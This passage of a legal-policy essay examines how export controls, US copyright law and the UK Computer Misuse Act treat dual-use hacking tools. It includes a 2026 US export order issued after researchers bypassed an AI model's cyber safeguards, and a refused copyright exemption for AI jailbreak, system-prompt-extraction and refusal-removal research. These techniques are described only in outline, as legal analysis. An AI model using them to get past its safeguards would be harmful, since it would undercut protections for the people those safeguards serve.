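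Some of the other objections were weaker. Bratus argued that the rule would cover Nmap and other free tools, but the regulations exclude published software, as the Bureau had pointed out. EFF thought that a plain reading of the proposal covered exploits themselves, which the Bureau expressly denied. EFF made a stronger point when it compared the proposal with the British version of the same controls, which did not affect vulnerability reporting. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) accepted that the controls were not meant to restrict exploits, but found that the American text lacked "strong and clear protections" for research.

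The Bureau received almost 300 comments and never put the proposal into force, but Hewlett-Packard still withdrew from a hacking contest that year because of the Wassenaar controls. The Bureau later grouped the complaints into three kinds in the Federal Register (2021). Commenters had said that the entries described the wrong things, that they put an unnecessary licensing burden on legitimate business, and that the control on technical information could cripple research. Much of the troublesome wording, including "communication with", came from the Wassenaar text. The United States renegotiated that text with the other members in 2016 and 2017 instead of amending its own proposal.

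### The 2017 changes

In December 2017 the Wassenaar Arrangement published three changes to its controls on intrusion software. One replaced the phrase about operating and communicating with intrusion software with "command and control". A malware sandbox communicates with malware but does not direct an attack with it, so it should now fall outside the entry. Another change excluded products that only deliver basic software updates.

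The third change exempted technical information that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response" from the control. Vulnerability disclosure covers identifying a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. Cyber incident response covers giving necessary information about an attack to the people responsible for dealing with it.

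Google got most of the exception it had asked for. But both definitions depend on who receives the information. A researcher who explains a new exploit technique to a friend at a foreign university, because it is interesting and might lead to a better defence, is not clearly talking to someone "responsible for" fixing anything. The exclusion also covers only information, not the software platforms that generate or deliver exploits.

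### The American rule of 2021

The Bureau published a new rule in October 2021, almost eight years after the Wassenaar members had agreed on the controls. It was an "interim final rule", which has legal force but invites comments. The Bureau postponed its start from 19 January 2022 to 7 March, as Mohawk Global's *Interim rule for new cybersecurity export controls delayed to March* (2022) reported. That May it issued a final version with further changes in response to comments, according to KPMG's *U.S. final rule, information security controls of cybersecurity items* (2022).

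The rule keeps the function test but adds a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, or ACE, which allows exports to most countries without an application. Suppose an American company sells a platform for delivering exploits in penetration tests. Under the text in the Federal Register, the outcome depends on the customer:

- A private company in France can have it under ACE.
- A bank in China can also have it, because ACE favours banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of American companies.
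- A Chinese software company generally cannot, unless the export is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response.
- A Chinese government agency cannot, and nor can anyone in a country under a US embargo, such as Iran.

Where ACE does not apply, the company can still look for another exception or apply for a licence.

ACE is also unavailable to an exporter who knows, or has "reason to know", that someone will use the item against a computer system without the owner's authorisation. So the drafters started with a definition that ignored purpose but had to reintroduce a test of criminal use. The "reason to know" standard is stricter for suppliers than the treaties' requirement of intent, since a seller can lose the exception by ignoring obvious warning signs.

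The Bureau estimated that the rule would add only 170 licence applications a year, which would take 84 hours in total and cost $2,520. Google alone had predicted thousands of applications under the 2015 text. Even if Google exaggerated somewhat, the renegotiation seems to have greatly reduced the burden.

The Bureau's figure, though, is based on recorded shipments and the time needed to fill in a form, so it excludes the hours a company spends finding out whether it needs a licence, which can be difficult. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) described ACE as "highly fact-specific" and useful only for a narrow subset of transactions. For example, "government end user" includes state-run research institutes and individuals acting on a government's behalf, so an exporter may need to know who employs a foreign researcher and whom she is working for. Governments in some friendly places,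 including Israel and Taiwan, are also restricted customers, with exceptions for incident response and criminal investigations.

### Why published software falls outside the rules

American export rules do not apply to published software or technology, as defined in section 734.7 of the regulations, so a developer can put nmap or a free exploit framework on a public website without asking where the users live. According to the Bureau's 2015 answers, the exclusion also covers information released at an open conference and material that a researcher sends to the organisers for publication.

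Under the American rules, uploading criminal malware for anyone to download can take it out of the controls altogether, while sending it privately to one trusted colleague abroad may require a licence. Under section 202c of the German Criminal Code, by contrast, the same upload can make an honest tester liable.

The exclusion protects open-source developers and academic publishing. The *Harvard Law Review* essay connects this protection with the constitutional right to free speech. But the exclusion leaves out much of the work defenders do in confidence. Bratus mentioned paid training courses at security conferences, where speakers spend several days teaching techniques they only outline in their public talks. The organisers do not release the course materials, so the exclusion does not cover them.

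The exclusion for published software limits what export controls can achieve, because an attacker in an embargoed country can download anything that is public. The same exclusion would apply to any proposal to control open-weight models through export law, unless the proposal changed the law.

### Model weights and the rule of January 2025

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned exports of advanced chips, but it also put the weights of certain AI models on the control list for the first time. The weight controls applied only to closed models, whose weights are not published.

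Model weights suit export law fairly well because someone can copy them and send them abroad. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called them "the cleanest fit" for export-control powers. A control on closed weights could stop a company from sending its best model to a foreign data centre, but it could not restrict a comparable model that anyone could already download.

The weights control did not last long enough for anyone to tell whether it worked. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). As a result, the control list had no entry for model weights when the government next wanted to restrict a model.

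### The letter of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model. The letter also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes.

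The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, to whom the letter did not apply.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. According to Rozenshtein, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks compared the result to a working "cyber weapon" and said that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, that the technique had revealed only a few minor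 flaws that were already known.

Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could reproduce the one working exploit. Anthropic produced this evidence in its own defence, but it is specific enough for others to check. The Commerce Department has not published a technical assessment that addresses these findings.

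On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing the Bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026), and access returned on 1 July. Before he lifted the controls, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

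### Whether using a model is an export

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The Commerce Department has used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese customers. Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

It had two legal bases, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the Bureau require a licence where an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither obviously supports restricting a civilian's use of a chatbot in Canada.

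A more basic difficulty is that people who use Fable 5 never receive the model, because the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Bureau concluded that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its supporters thought existing law did not cover it.

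The government could argue that access to a model can transfer some of its abilities, because a foreign company can ask it huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. The answers themselves might also count as controlled technology if they contain what someone needs to build an exploit platform. The essay in the Harvard Law Review found the distillation argument weak, because giving a finished program to a foreign national in the United States is not a deemed export under the regulations, even though a skilled person could reconstruct source code from it. The second argument would justify restricting those answers, but the letter restricted the whole model.

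The essay also suggested that Anthropic might rely on the exclusion for published software, since so many people were using Fable 5. That seems doubtful, because the public could use the model but could not obtain a copy. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, arguing among other things that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers.

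### A public rule and a private letter compared

The 2021 rule is hard to read, but any exporter can look up the definition and ask a lawyer whether a product meets it. The June letter named two products without defining a function. Other developers did not see the text until Bloomberg published it four days later, and they could not tell from it which abilities would lead to a similar letter.

Four members of the House wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask what standard he had applied and whether other models had the same ability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The second question would have been awkward for any drafter because, if Anthropic's tests were right, a control defined by what Fable 5 did for the Amazon researchers would also have covered many models already in use. Naming two products avoided that result but left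 it unclear why those two were different.

Unclear limits also created extra work for customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to look for internal tools and automated agents that might call the models indirectly, and to find out which foreign employees could use the models.

The letter took effect the day it arrived, while the controls on intrusion software took more than eight years to get from the Wassenaar meeting to an American rule in force. That delay was also a problem, because for most of the period the United States did not apply the agreed controls to the surveillance tools that had prompted them. If a model could give many people the means to attack power grids, no government would wait for a round of public comments before acting.

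But speed made mistakes more harmful. The commenters in 2015 pointed out that the proposal covered malware sandboxes before anyone needed a licence for one. In 2026, users were the first to discover how far the order reached, when they lost access. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, counted 18 days without the models. Defenders lost them too, including the partners who had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws. The letter was quick to undo, though Anthropic had to negotiate its withdrawal with the department that had issued it.

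It is harder to say whether the order itself was a mistake. The government withdrew it after Anthropic added a new filter, which fits the government's view that there was a real problem and Anthropic fixed it. It fits Anthropic's view that the problem was minor equally well, since a company whose main product is offline would want to fix even a minor problem quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter was based on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. According to S&P Global (2026), he also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter, and said that the law did not require them to. Such a review might have shown whether weaker models could do the same thing.

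The law did not require the Bureau to invite public comments on the earlier rules either, as both the 2015 proposal and the 2021 rule state, but the Bureau invited them anyway. In the 2021 rule, it took a middle course by setting a date for the controls to begin and taking comments in the meantime. Mayer Brown suggested that, for AI, the Bureau could instead publish a temporary entry on the control list with the technical features that worry it, so that every developer could see where the limit was.

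For now the government relies on a voluntary arrangement. An executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for developers to show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI, too, first released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, at the government's request. When asked at the July hearing what would make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew the Bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

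## Defining a tool by the protection it defeats in US copyright law

American export rules don't restrict published software, but American copyright law can, and a court has used it to order a program removed from a website. The law is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998. It defines a banned tool by the digital lock the tool removes. Copyright owners put these locks on their works, such as the encryption on a film disc or the password on a streaming service.

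### The lock, the act and the tool

The statute, which appears in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, forbids circumventing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. Circumventing includes decrypting the work, or bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure, without the copyright owner's authority. A measure "effectively controls access" if people ordinarily need to apply information (such as a password), a process or a treatment, with the owner's authority, to gain access to the work.

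US copyright law also bans making, importing, offering to the public, providing or otherwise trafficking in technology for circumventing measures that control access to a work. A parallel ban covers tools for circumventing measures that let people view a work but not copy it.

Congress wanted to stop piracy before anyone had copied anything, much as the drafters of the Budapest Convention wanted to stop hacking "at the source". But someone who decrypts a film to quote ten seconds of it in a review may violate section 1201 without infringing any copyright. One federal appeals court, in a dispute over garage-door openers, read the section as covering only circumvention that has some reasonable relationship to infringement. Judge Pillard (2024) wrote in *Matthew Green v. DOJ* that no other appeals court had adopted that reading by August 2024.

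A supplier can generally violate the tool ban without intending that anyone do wrong. Intent mainly affects the penalty. A violation is a crime only if it is wilful and for commercial advantage or private financial gain, and a first offence carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have brought such charges against people who sold counterfeit satellite television cards and chips that let game consoles play pirated games. Anyone injured by a violation can also sue for an injunction or for damages of $200 to $2,500 per device, whether or not the supplier made money. A court may reduce the damages if the supplier proves they had no reason to think they were breaking the law.

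### Three tests for a free program

A tool falls under the ban if it meets any one of three tests:

1. Someone designed or produced it primarily to circumvent a lock.
2. It has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" apart from circumvention.
3. The supplier, or someone working with the supplier, markets it for circumvention, and the supplier knows this.

Suppose a student writes a program that strips the encryption from e-books so that blind readers can have them read aloud, and posts it on her website for free.

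The program's price does not matter under the first test. She designed the program to remove encryption, so it very probably meets the test, whatever her reason for wanting the encryption removed. The wording resembles the Budapest Convention's purpose test, but section 1201 does not require the purpose to be a crime. It is enough that someone made the program to get around a technical protection.

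The second test works badly for free software. If the student's program could also repair damaged e-book files, and thousands of people used it for that, the use would be valuable. But it would be hard to say whether the use was "commercially significant", because nobody pays for it and the statute does not define the phrase. A court could treat a use as commercially significant if people would otherwise pay for it. Read literally, though, the test favours a company that sells a dual-use product over a volunteer who gives one away.

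The third test depends on whether a free download page counts as marketing, which the statute also leaves open. A page headed "Remove the encryption from your e-books" promotes the program for circumvention, even if nobody pays. If the student posted the file with no description, this test probably wouldn't cover her, but the first would still apply.

She is protected from prison if she sells nothing and gains nothing else from the release, but a publisher can still sue her.

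### DeCSS and the website that published it

The leading case concerned DeCSS, a free program that decrypts a DVD and saves the film as an ordinary file. In the 1990s the film studios protected DVDs with an encryption system called CSS and gave the decryption keys only to manufacturers who agreed to keep them secret. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online reverse-engineered a licensed player and extracted the keys. Johansen then wrote DeCSS, apparently while trying to build a player for the Linux operating system, which had no licensed one.

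That November Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted DeCSS on his website with an article about how the encryption had been broken. He said leaving out the code would have been like printing a story about a picture without the picture. Hundreds of other sites also posted DeCSS. Eight studios sued Corley in January 2000, and the trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, ordered him to take the program down. Corley complied but kept links to other sites that had it.

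Kaplan found that posting DeCSS clearly met the first test. He dismissed the Linux argument as irrelevant and rejected the claim that, because a teenager had broken CSS, it could not "effectively" control access. He then barred Corley from posting the program and from knowingly linking to it in order to spread it. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, upheld the order in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001).

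The studios had only indirect evidence that DeCSS had led to any piracy. Kaplan hoped his ruling would warn others, but the program was still widely available elsewhere when he issued it. The injunction therefore did little to keep DeCSS from anyone who wanted it, though it did restrict what one journalist could publish. Hilden (2001) criticised the ruling on that ground in *The Dubious Logic of Prohibiting Journalists from Posting*.

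### Permission to pick the lock, but not to share the pick

Congress expected the ban on circumvention to sometimes prevent lawful uses, so every three years the Librarian of Congress grants temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. In October 2024 the Register recommended more than two dozen exemptions, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). One lets people bypass digital locks to repair commercial food equipment in shops and restaurants.

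These exemptions cover only the act of circumvention, and section 1201(a)(1)(E) bars their use as a defence to the ban on tools. A café owner may bypass the lock on her ice cream machine to repair it, but no exemption protects a programmer who sells or gives her software designed to do so. The exemptions are therefore most useful to people who can write their own tools, and even they risk liability because the ban also covers manufacture.

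Two permanent exceptions for research go further and allow some tools.

| | Who may circumvent | Which tools the exception allows |
|---|---|---|
| Three-yearly exemptions | Users in the categories the Librarian lists | None |
| Encryption research, section 1201(g) | Good-faith researchers who lawfully obtained the encrypted work and tried to get permission | Tools for the researcher's own work, which may go to collaborators and to people checking the results |
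| Security testing, section 1201(j) | Good-faith testers with the authorisation of the system's owner or operator | Tools made or distributed solely for such testing, if they do not "otherwise violate" the tool ban |

A court deciding whether encryption research qualifies for the exception must consider whether the researcher is studying, working or suitably trained in the field, which puts a self-taught hobbyist at a disadvantage. It must also consider how the researcher spread the findings and whether they notified the copyright owner. Neither exception protects research that breaks another law, such as the main federal statute on computer crime.

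The security testing exception requires permission, so it excludes a researcher who examines a product without asking its maker. If the lock is on a device, owning the device may be enough, since the owner can authorise the test. The clause on testing tools is also close to circular, because it lifts the tool ban for a testing tool on condition that the tool does not otherwise violate the ban. This makes it hard to tell what the clause adds.

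Two early episodes gave researchers reason to worry. Edward Felten, a university professor, decrypted software that protected digital music and was threatened with liability if he presented his findings. Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, faced criminal charges under the tool ban. Felten's case is perhaps more troubling for research, because the threat concerned a talk. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, written soon after the Corley decision, noted that neither episode had produced a definitive ruling on what the law meant.

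Matthew Green, a Johns Hopkins University computer scientist who had found flaws in car anti-theft systems and Apple's iMessage, described a similar problem in a lawsuit he brought in 2016. He called the security-testing exception "overly narrow and vague" and said that fear of liability had deterred him from investigating some devices and from telling others about vulnerabilities. The Librarian had given security researchers an exemption in 2015, which he also considered too narrow. He got the exemption he wanted in 2018, but it covered his research and not supplying tools.

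### What the courts decided about code as speech

Corley and Green both argued that section 1201 violated the First Amendment's protection of speech. The Second Circuit agreed with Corley on the preliminary question of whether computer code is speech. It compared a program to a recipe, which is still speech even though following it requires an oven.

He still lost, because code also makes a computer do something. The Second Circuit held that the DMCA applied to DeCSS "solely because of its capacity to instruct a computer". American courts are most suspicious of laws that restrict speech because of its topic or message. A law that applies regardless of the message has to pass an easier test, called intermediate scrutiny. The government must have an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and the law must not restrict speech more than that interest requires. The court found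 that the ban on posting DeCSS met this test.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the same result twice in Green's lawsuit. FindLaw's *Green v. United States Department of Justice* reproduces the first opinion, from December 2022. Green's co-plaintiff, the inventor Andrew Huang, wanted to sell a device that would record protected video streams, and to publish its code. The judges accepted evidence that the device would defeat nearly every system for protecting streamed video and that copyright owners would not release valuable digital works without such protection. They held that section 1201 "easily survives" intermediate scrutiny.

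Green wanted to publish a textbook containing code that could bypass security measures. The government's lawyer conceded that publishing it was legal, even if readers could assemble a working tool from the book. Green therefore faced no credible threat of prosecution, and the court did not need to decide whether the Constitution protected him.

The two men then asked the court to strike down the relevant parts of section 1201 altogether, and in August 2024 it refused. Pillard wrote that the section regulates conduct, and agreed with the government that selling circumvention tools is no more expressive than selling lock picks for breaking into bookshops. She also rejected the argument that the exemptions granted every three years amounted to a censorship system.

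These decisions suggest that Congress could ban the publication of some software, including free source code, without violating the First Amendment. The exclusion for published software in the export rules is therefore partly a policy choice. A ban is most likely to survive a challenge if it targets what a program does when run. A ban on papers explaining how to remove a model's refusals would be much harder to defend, because it would restrict information based on its subject. The distinction can be narrow, since the same code in Green's textbook might be lawful in print but unlawful as a download.

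The precedents bind federal courts only in their own regions. The government also had evidence about the film market that it could not simply reuse for AI. To defend a restriction on refusal-removal tools, it would have to show what harm they cause and why a narrower law would not be enough.

Someone who publishes an adapter might have a weaker claim than someone who publishes code that the publication counts as speech. The Second Circuit stressed that programmers can read code, even as raw ones and zeros, but nobody can read an adapter's parameters as instructions.

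### The AI research exemption that the Register refused

In the exemption round that began in 2023, a petitioner named Weiss asked for permission to circumvent locks on generative AI models to study bias. Supporters, including the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics, widened the request to "trustworthiness" research, which also covered outputs that were sexual, infringing or otherwise harmful. The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to stress the value of such research. Opponents included the bodies that license DVD and Blu-ray encryption, which feared that the exemption would extend to any disc player containing AI.

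The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian agreed in October 2024. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), Perlmutter reasoned mostly that section 1201 was the wrong law for the researchers' problem. Their evidence concerned models that companies run on their own servers, where a company can close a researcher's account or change the model halfway through a study. An exemption from section 1201 would not prevent either. One paper the researchers cited said that legal protections in general would not prevent them.

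She also doubted that the researchers were circumventing anything:

- **Accounts.** Some researchers opened new accounts after a ban. Most trial courts have held that using valid login details is not circumvention, even without permission. Breaking the login system would be different.
- **Rate limits.** Researchers who hit a cap on requests could wait longer between them, which is closer to obeying the limit than to evading it.
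- **Refusals and filters.** A jailbreak prompt is a request worded to get an answer that a model would normally refuse. The system processes it like any other prompt, and an almost unlimited variety of prompts gets through anyway.
- **Fine-tuning.** Safety training is unlikely to count as an effective access control, partly because research had shown that harmless fine-tuning can wear it away by accident.

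Finally, the supporters had not identified any project that someone had abandoned because of section 1201. Midjourney, an image-generation company, had banned one author of an article about plagiarism by its system, but he opened two more accounts and finished the project. Perlmutter accepted that researchers could prove a chilling effect without showing that anyone had threatened them with legal action. But since she thought a claim under section 1201 would probably fail, she wanted concrete examples. She added that an unnecessary exemption might do harm by implying that everyone it didn't cover was breaking the law.

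The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency the Register must consult, agreed with most of this analysis but supported an exemption. It gave more weight to researchers' statements that the law deterred them. It also thought that one technique, using a jailbreak prompt to extract a model's "system prompt" (the hidden instructions its operator adds to a conversation), did count as circumvention.

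The denial was partly good news for researchers, because the Copyright Office had concluded that they probably did not need an exemption. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office told IPWatchdog that the decision was not a judgement on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201" (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). But Perlmutter ruled on a limited record, and a company could still sue and a court could disagree. Even a successful petition would not have let anyone publish a refusal-removal tool, because exemptions never extend to tools.

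The decision applies for three years from 28 October 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). Perlmutter invited researchers to return in the next round with better evidence and suggested that Congress might act in the meantime. Petitions for new exemptions in the last round were due in August 2023. On the same timetable, the next petitions would have been due in August 2026, and the decision would come in October 2027.

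### Whether a refusal is a lock

The best argument that a refusal resembles copy protection is that the statute defines circumvention broadly. The definition includes removing, deactivating or impairing a technological measure, and a refusal-removal tool does that to a model's safety training. CSS was also easy to defeat, so the ease of defeating refusals does not fully answer the argument. In the NTIA's example, the refusal protects the text of the system prompt, which might be a copyrighted work.

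Ordinary refusal training differs from the encryption on a DVD because it has no key. A licensed DVD player holds a key and uses it to open the film with the studios' permission. An AI developer issues no code that makes the model comply, and someone who has downloaded an open-weight model already has every parameter in it. Refusal usually withholds an answer that the model has not yet written, which is hard to describe as a work that the developer locked away.

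Downloaded models have no key, which seems to rule out the comparison with copyright law, but hosted models can be closer to the copyright case. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to approved partners, so approval worked rather like a key. If the company enforced this with a login, someone who hacked the login would be defeating what Perlmutter called a "paradigmatic" access control. Talking the public model, Fable 5, out of a refusal would not defeat a control of that kind.

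A drafter who wants to ban refusal-removal tools according to the safeguard they defeat would therefore need a new definition of that safeguard. The verb would also matter, because a ban on any software that "impairs" safety training could cover a hospital that fine-tunes a model on discharge letters and unknowingly weakens its refusals. The "primarily designed" test would spare both the hospital and the general fine-tuning library it used.

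## Choosing the mental element in the UK hacking-tool offence

German law, export controls and American copyright law all describe the tools they restrict. Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act instead covers any "article", even a screwdriver, according to Ormerod and Laird's textbook chapter *Computer misuse offences*. It therefore relies on the mental element to separate honest suppliers from criminal ones.

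### The three offences

Section 3A of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* (1990) now contains three offences:

1. Making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply an article, intending that someone use it to commit a computer misuse offence or to help commit one.
2. Supplying an article, or offering to, in the belief that it is "likely to be used" in that way.
3. Obtaining an article, either intending to use it for such an offence or "with a view to" someone supplying it for one.

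The relevant computer misuse offences are unauthorised access, impairing a computer and, since 2015, unauthorised acts that cause or risk serious damage. Each section 3A offence carries up to two years in prison.

For the first offence, the prosecution must prove that the accused made or supplied the article and intended it for criminal use. Someone who writes an exploit for a gang of thieves commits the offence as soon as the exploit is written, but a tester who writes the same exploit for a client does not, because the client has authorised the access.

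The second offence requires only belief, which the textbook places between suspicion and knowledge. A seller who merely wonders whether a customer is a thief does not commit it. The offence also covers only supply, so a researcher can write a program she expects criminals would misuse, as long as she keeps it to herself.

The third offence lets police act against a middleman before he has offered the tool to anyone. The textbook suggests reading "with a view to" as meaning purpose, as the Court of Appeal has done in another context, so foreseeing criminal supply would not be enough. In 2015 Parliament extended the offence to people who obtain a tool for their own use, to comply with the EU's directive on attacks against information systems. Possession alone is still not an offence, so if police find a password cracker on a laptop, prosecutors have to prove why the owner obtained it.

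### How "likely" got into the Act

In 2004 the All Party Internet Group, a group of parliamentarians, advised the government not to legislate on hacking tools (MacEwan, 2008, *The Computer Misuse Act 1990*). The government went ahead, but its first draft, the bill of January 2006, was fairly narrow. According to Pinsent Masons' *Computer Misuse Act could ban security tools*, the bill required that the accused knew or intended that someone would use the tool for hacking.

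In March the Home Office minister Hazel Blears tabled an amendment that added belief to the offence's mental element. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, thought the aim might have been to reach people who post software online with reckless disregard for its use. The text on the Open Rights Group's page *Police and Justice Act 2006* shows that the clause at that stage covered makers as well as suppliers. A developer could therefore have been guilty of writing a tool they never gave to anyone.

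When MPs raised concerns about the word "likely", Blears replied that it was "pretty well known in our legal system". MacEwan called this "woefully insufficient", given the trouble courts have had in defining mental elements. Over the next few months the government offered three explanations of the word:

- A Home Office letter, which the Earl of Northesk quoted in the Lords in July, said it meant "more likely than not".
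- In August the minister Vernon Coaker said the test was whether the person believed the tool would be used "more criminally than legitimately", as Howell reported.
- In October Lord Bassam told the Lords that it meant a belief in "a strong possibility".

These are different tests. A 30% chance of misuse might be a strong possibility, but it is not more likely than not. Coaker's version compares the amount of criminal and lawful use, which the clause does not mention. Struan Robertson, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, made this objection at the time, reading the clause as covering anyone who believed criminal use of any kind was likely, however much lawful use there was.

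Northesk, a Conservative peer, tried to delete the belief paragraph, which would have left only the offences requiring intent or a view to supply. He feared the clause could criminalize the police, who create and distribute hacking tools for forensic work, according to *Lord battles government over cybercrime laws* (Espiner, 2006). The attempt failed in committee in July, according to ZDNet UK's *Updated Computer Misuse Act* (2006). But the final Act applies the belief test only to suppliers, so the test does not cover developers who keep their work private.

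Richard Clayton, the Cambridge security researcher, told Pinsent Masons that people also feared the wide definition of "article" might include information about a security flaw. A software company could then use the law to stop researchers from publishing its mistakes.

The Act received royal assent in November 2006, but section 3A took effect in Scotland only in October 2007 and in the rest of the UK a year later. The Register, which the Open Rights Group quotes, attributed the delay to the Serious Crime Bill, then before Parliament. That bill created general offences of encouraging or assisting crime, and the government wanted to avoid an overlap. In the meantime, a Lords committee warned that the amendments put legitimate researchers at risk of prosecution. It urged the Crown Prosecution Service to quickly publish the guidance that Coaker had promised for the summer of 2007.

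### What prosecutors consider

The guidance came out on the last day of December. Clayton reported on Light Blue Touchpaper that it did not mention the 50% test the Home Office had suggested. Instead, it listed five questions, which the Crown Prosecution Service still uses:

1. Did someone develop the article "primarily, deliberately and for the sole purpose" of committing a computer misuse offence?
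2. Is it on sale widely, through legitimate commercial channels?
3. Do many people use it for legitimate purposes?
4. Does it have a substantial installation base?
5. How does the context of the offence compare with the article's original purpose?

The first question restores the purpose test that Parliament left out of section 3A. It also combines "primarily" with "sole", although the drafters of the Budapest Convention had treated these as alternatives and rejected "sole" as too narrow. Clayton thought the law would have been sensible if it had originally included words like "primarily" and "deliberately".

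His main objection was that the second question seemed to assume that companies sell most software. Nmap and many other tools that testers use every day are free. A new tool has no installation base, however useful it is, and Virus Bulletin's *Guidelines issued for UK hacker tool ban* (2008) reported a related criticism that the guidelines would also fail to account for new products.

Prosecutors also look at what the article does and at what thought the suspect gave to who would use it. The guidance contrasts circulating a tool to "a closed and vetted list of IT security professionals" with posting it openly. Here is how three tools compare:

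| | Nmap | A researcher's new free scanner | A remote-access program sold on a criminal forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made solely for crime | No | No | Probably, judging by the advertisement |
| On sale through legitimate channels | No, it is a free download | No | No |
| Widely used for legitimate purposes | Yes | Not yet | No |
| Given only to vetted professionals | No | No | No |

The new scanner differs from the criminal program only in the first row. A sensible prosecutor would give that row the most weight, but the guidance does not rank the questions. Clayton pointed out that the questions apply only when prosecutors decide whether to charge someone. At trial, the judge explains the Act to the jury, and the guidance binds neither of them.

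Clayton suggested in a comment under his post that a hacking conference might hold a session on the Act and ask people to sign a promise to obey it, though he admitted that this might be only for show. Another commenter replied that the promise could backfire, because asking for it shows that the organisers have thought about misuse. Both could be right, since a signed promise is some evidence both that the organisers trusted the audience and that they saw a risk.

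The original guidance also told prosecutors that a legitimate industry makes such articles to test and audit computers, according to a quotation in the comments. The Computer Crime Research Center quoted the next part, which said that prosecutors had to establish criminal intent for dual-use tools. Robertson thought researchers might take "some comfort" from this.

The current version of the guidance no longer mentions the industry. It states generally that the prosecution must prove "the necessary intent", then explains that the second offence requires belief and that "mere suspicion is not enough". This describes the Act more accurately but is less reassuring, because a supplier can commit the second offence without criminal intent. It also wrongly states that the Act does not define "article", although section 3A(4) sets out what the word includes.

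A 2020 revision of the prosecutorial guidance added public interest factors, such as the harm to victims and whether the suspect mainly wanted money. The CyberUp Campaign's *Updated prosecutorial guidance 'does not provide certainty'* (2020) argued that only a change in the law would give researchers the reassurance they need. Peers were still debating a defence for researchers in March 2026, according to Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026).

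### One program, 5,000 downloads

It is still unclear what "likely" means for a program that anyone can download. Suppose a developer puts a free password cracker on her website and 5,000 people download it. She correctly believes that each of them, acting independently, has a 0.1% chance of using it to break into someone's account.

She should expect 5,000 × 0.001 = 5 criminal users. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^5,000, or about 99.3%, even though the chance that any particular person who downloads the program will misuse it is one in a thousand.

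Whether she believes that the article is "likely to be used" for an offence depends on what the article is. If it is the program, criminal use is almost certain. If it is the copy that one person downloads, criminal use is very unlikely. The answer also depends on whose explanation of "likely" a court accepts:

| Meaning of "likely" | If the article is one copy | If the article is the program |
|---|---|---|
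| More likely than not (Home Office letter) | Not guilty | Guilty |
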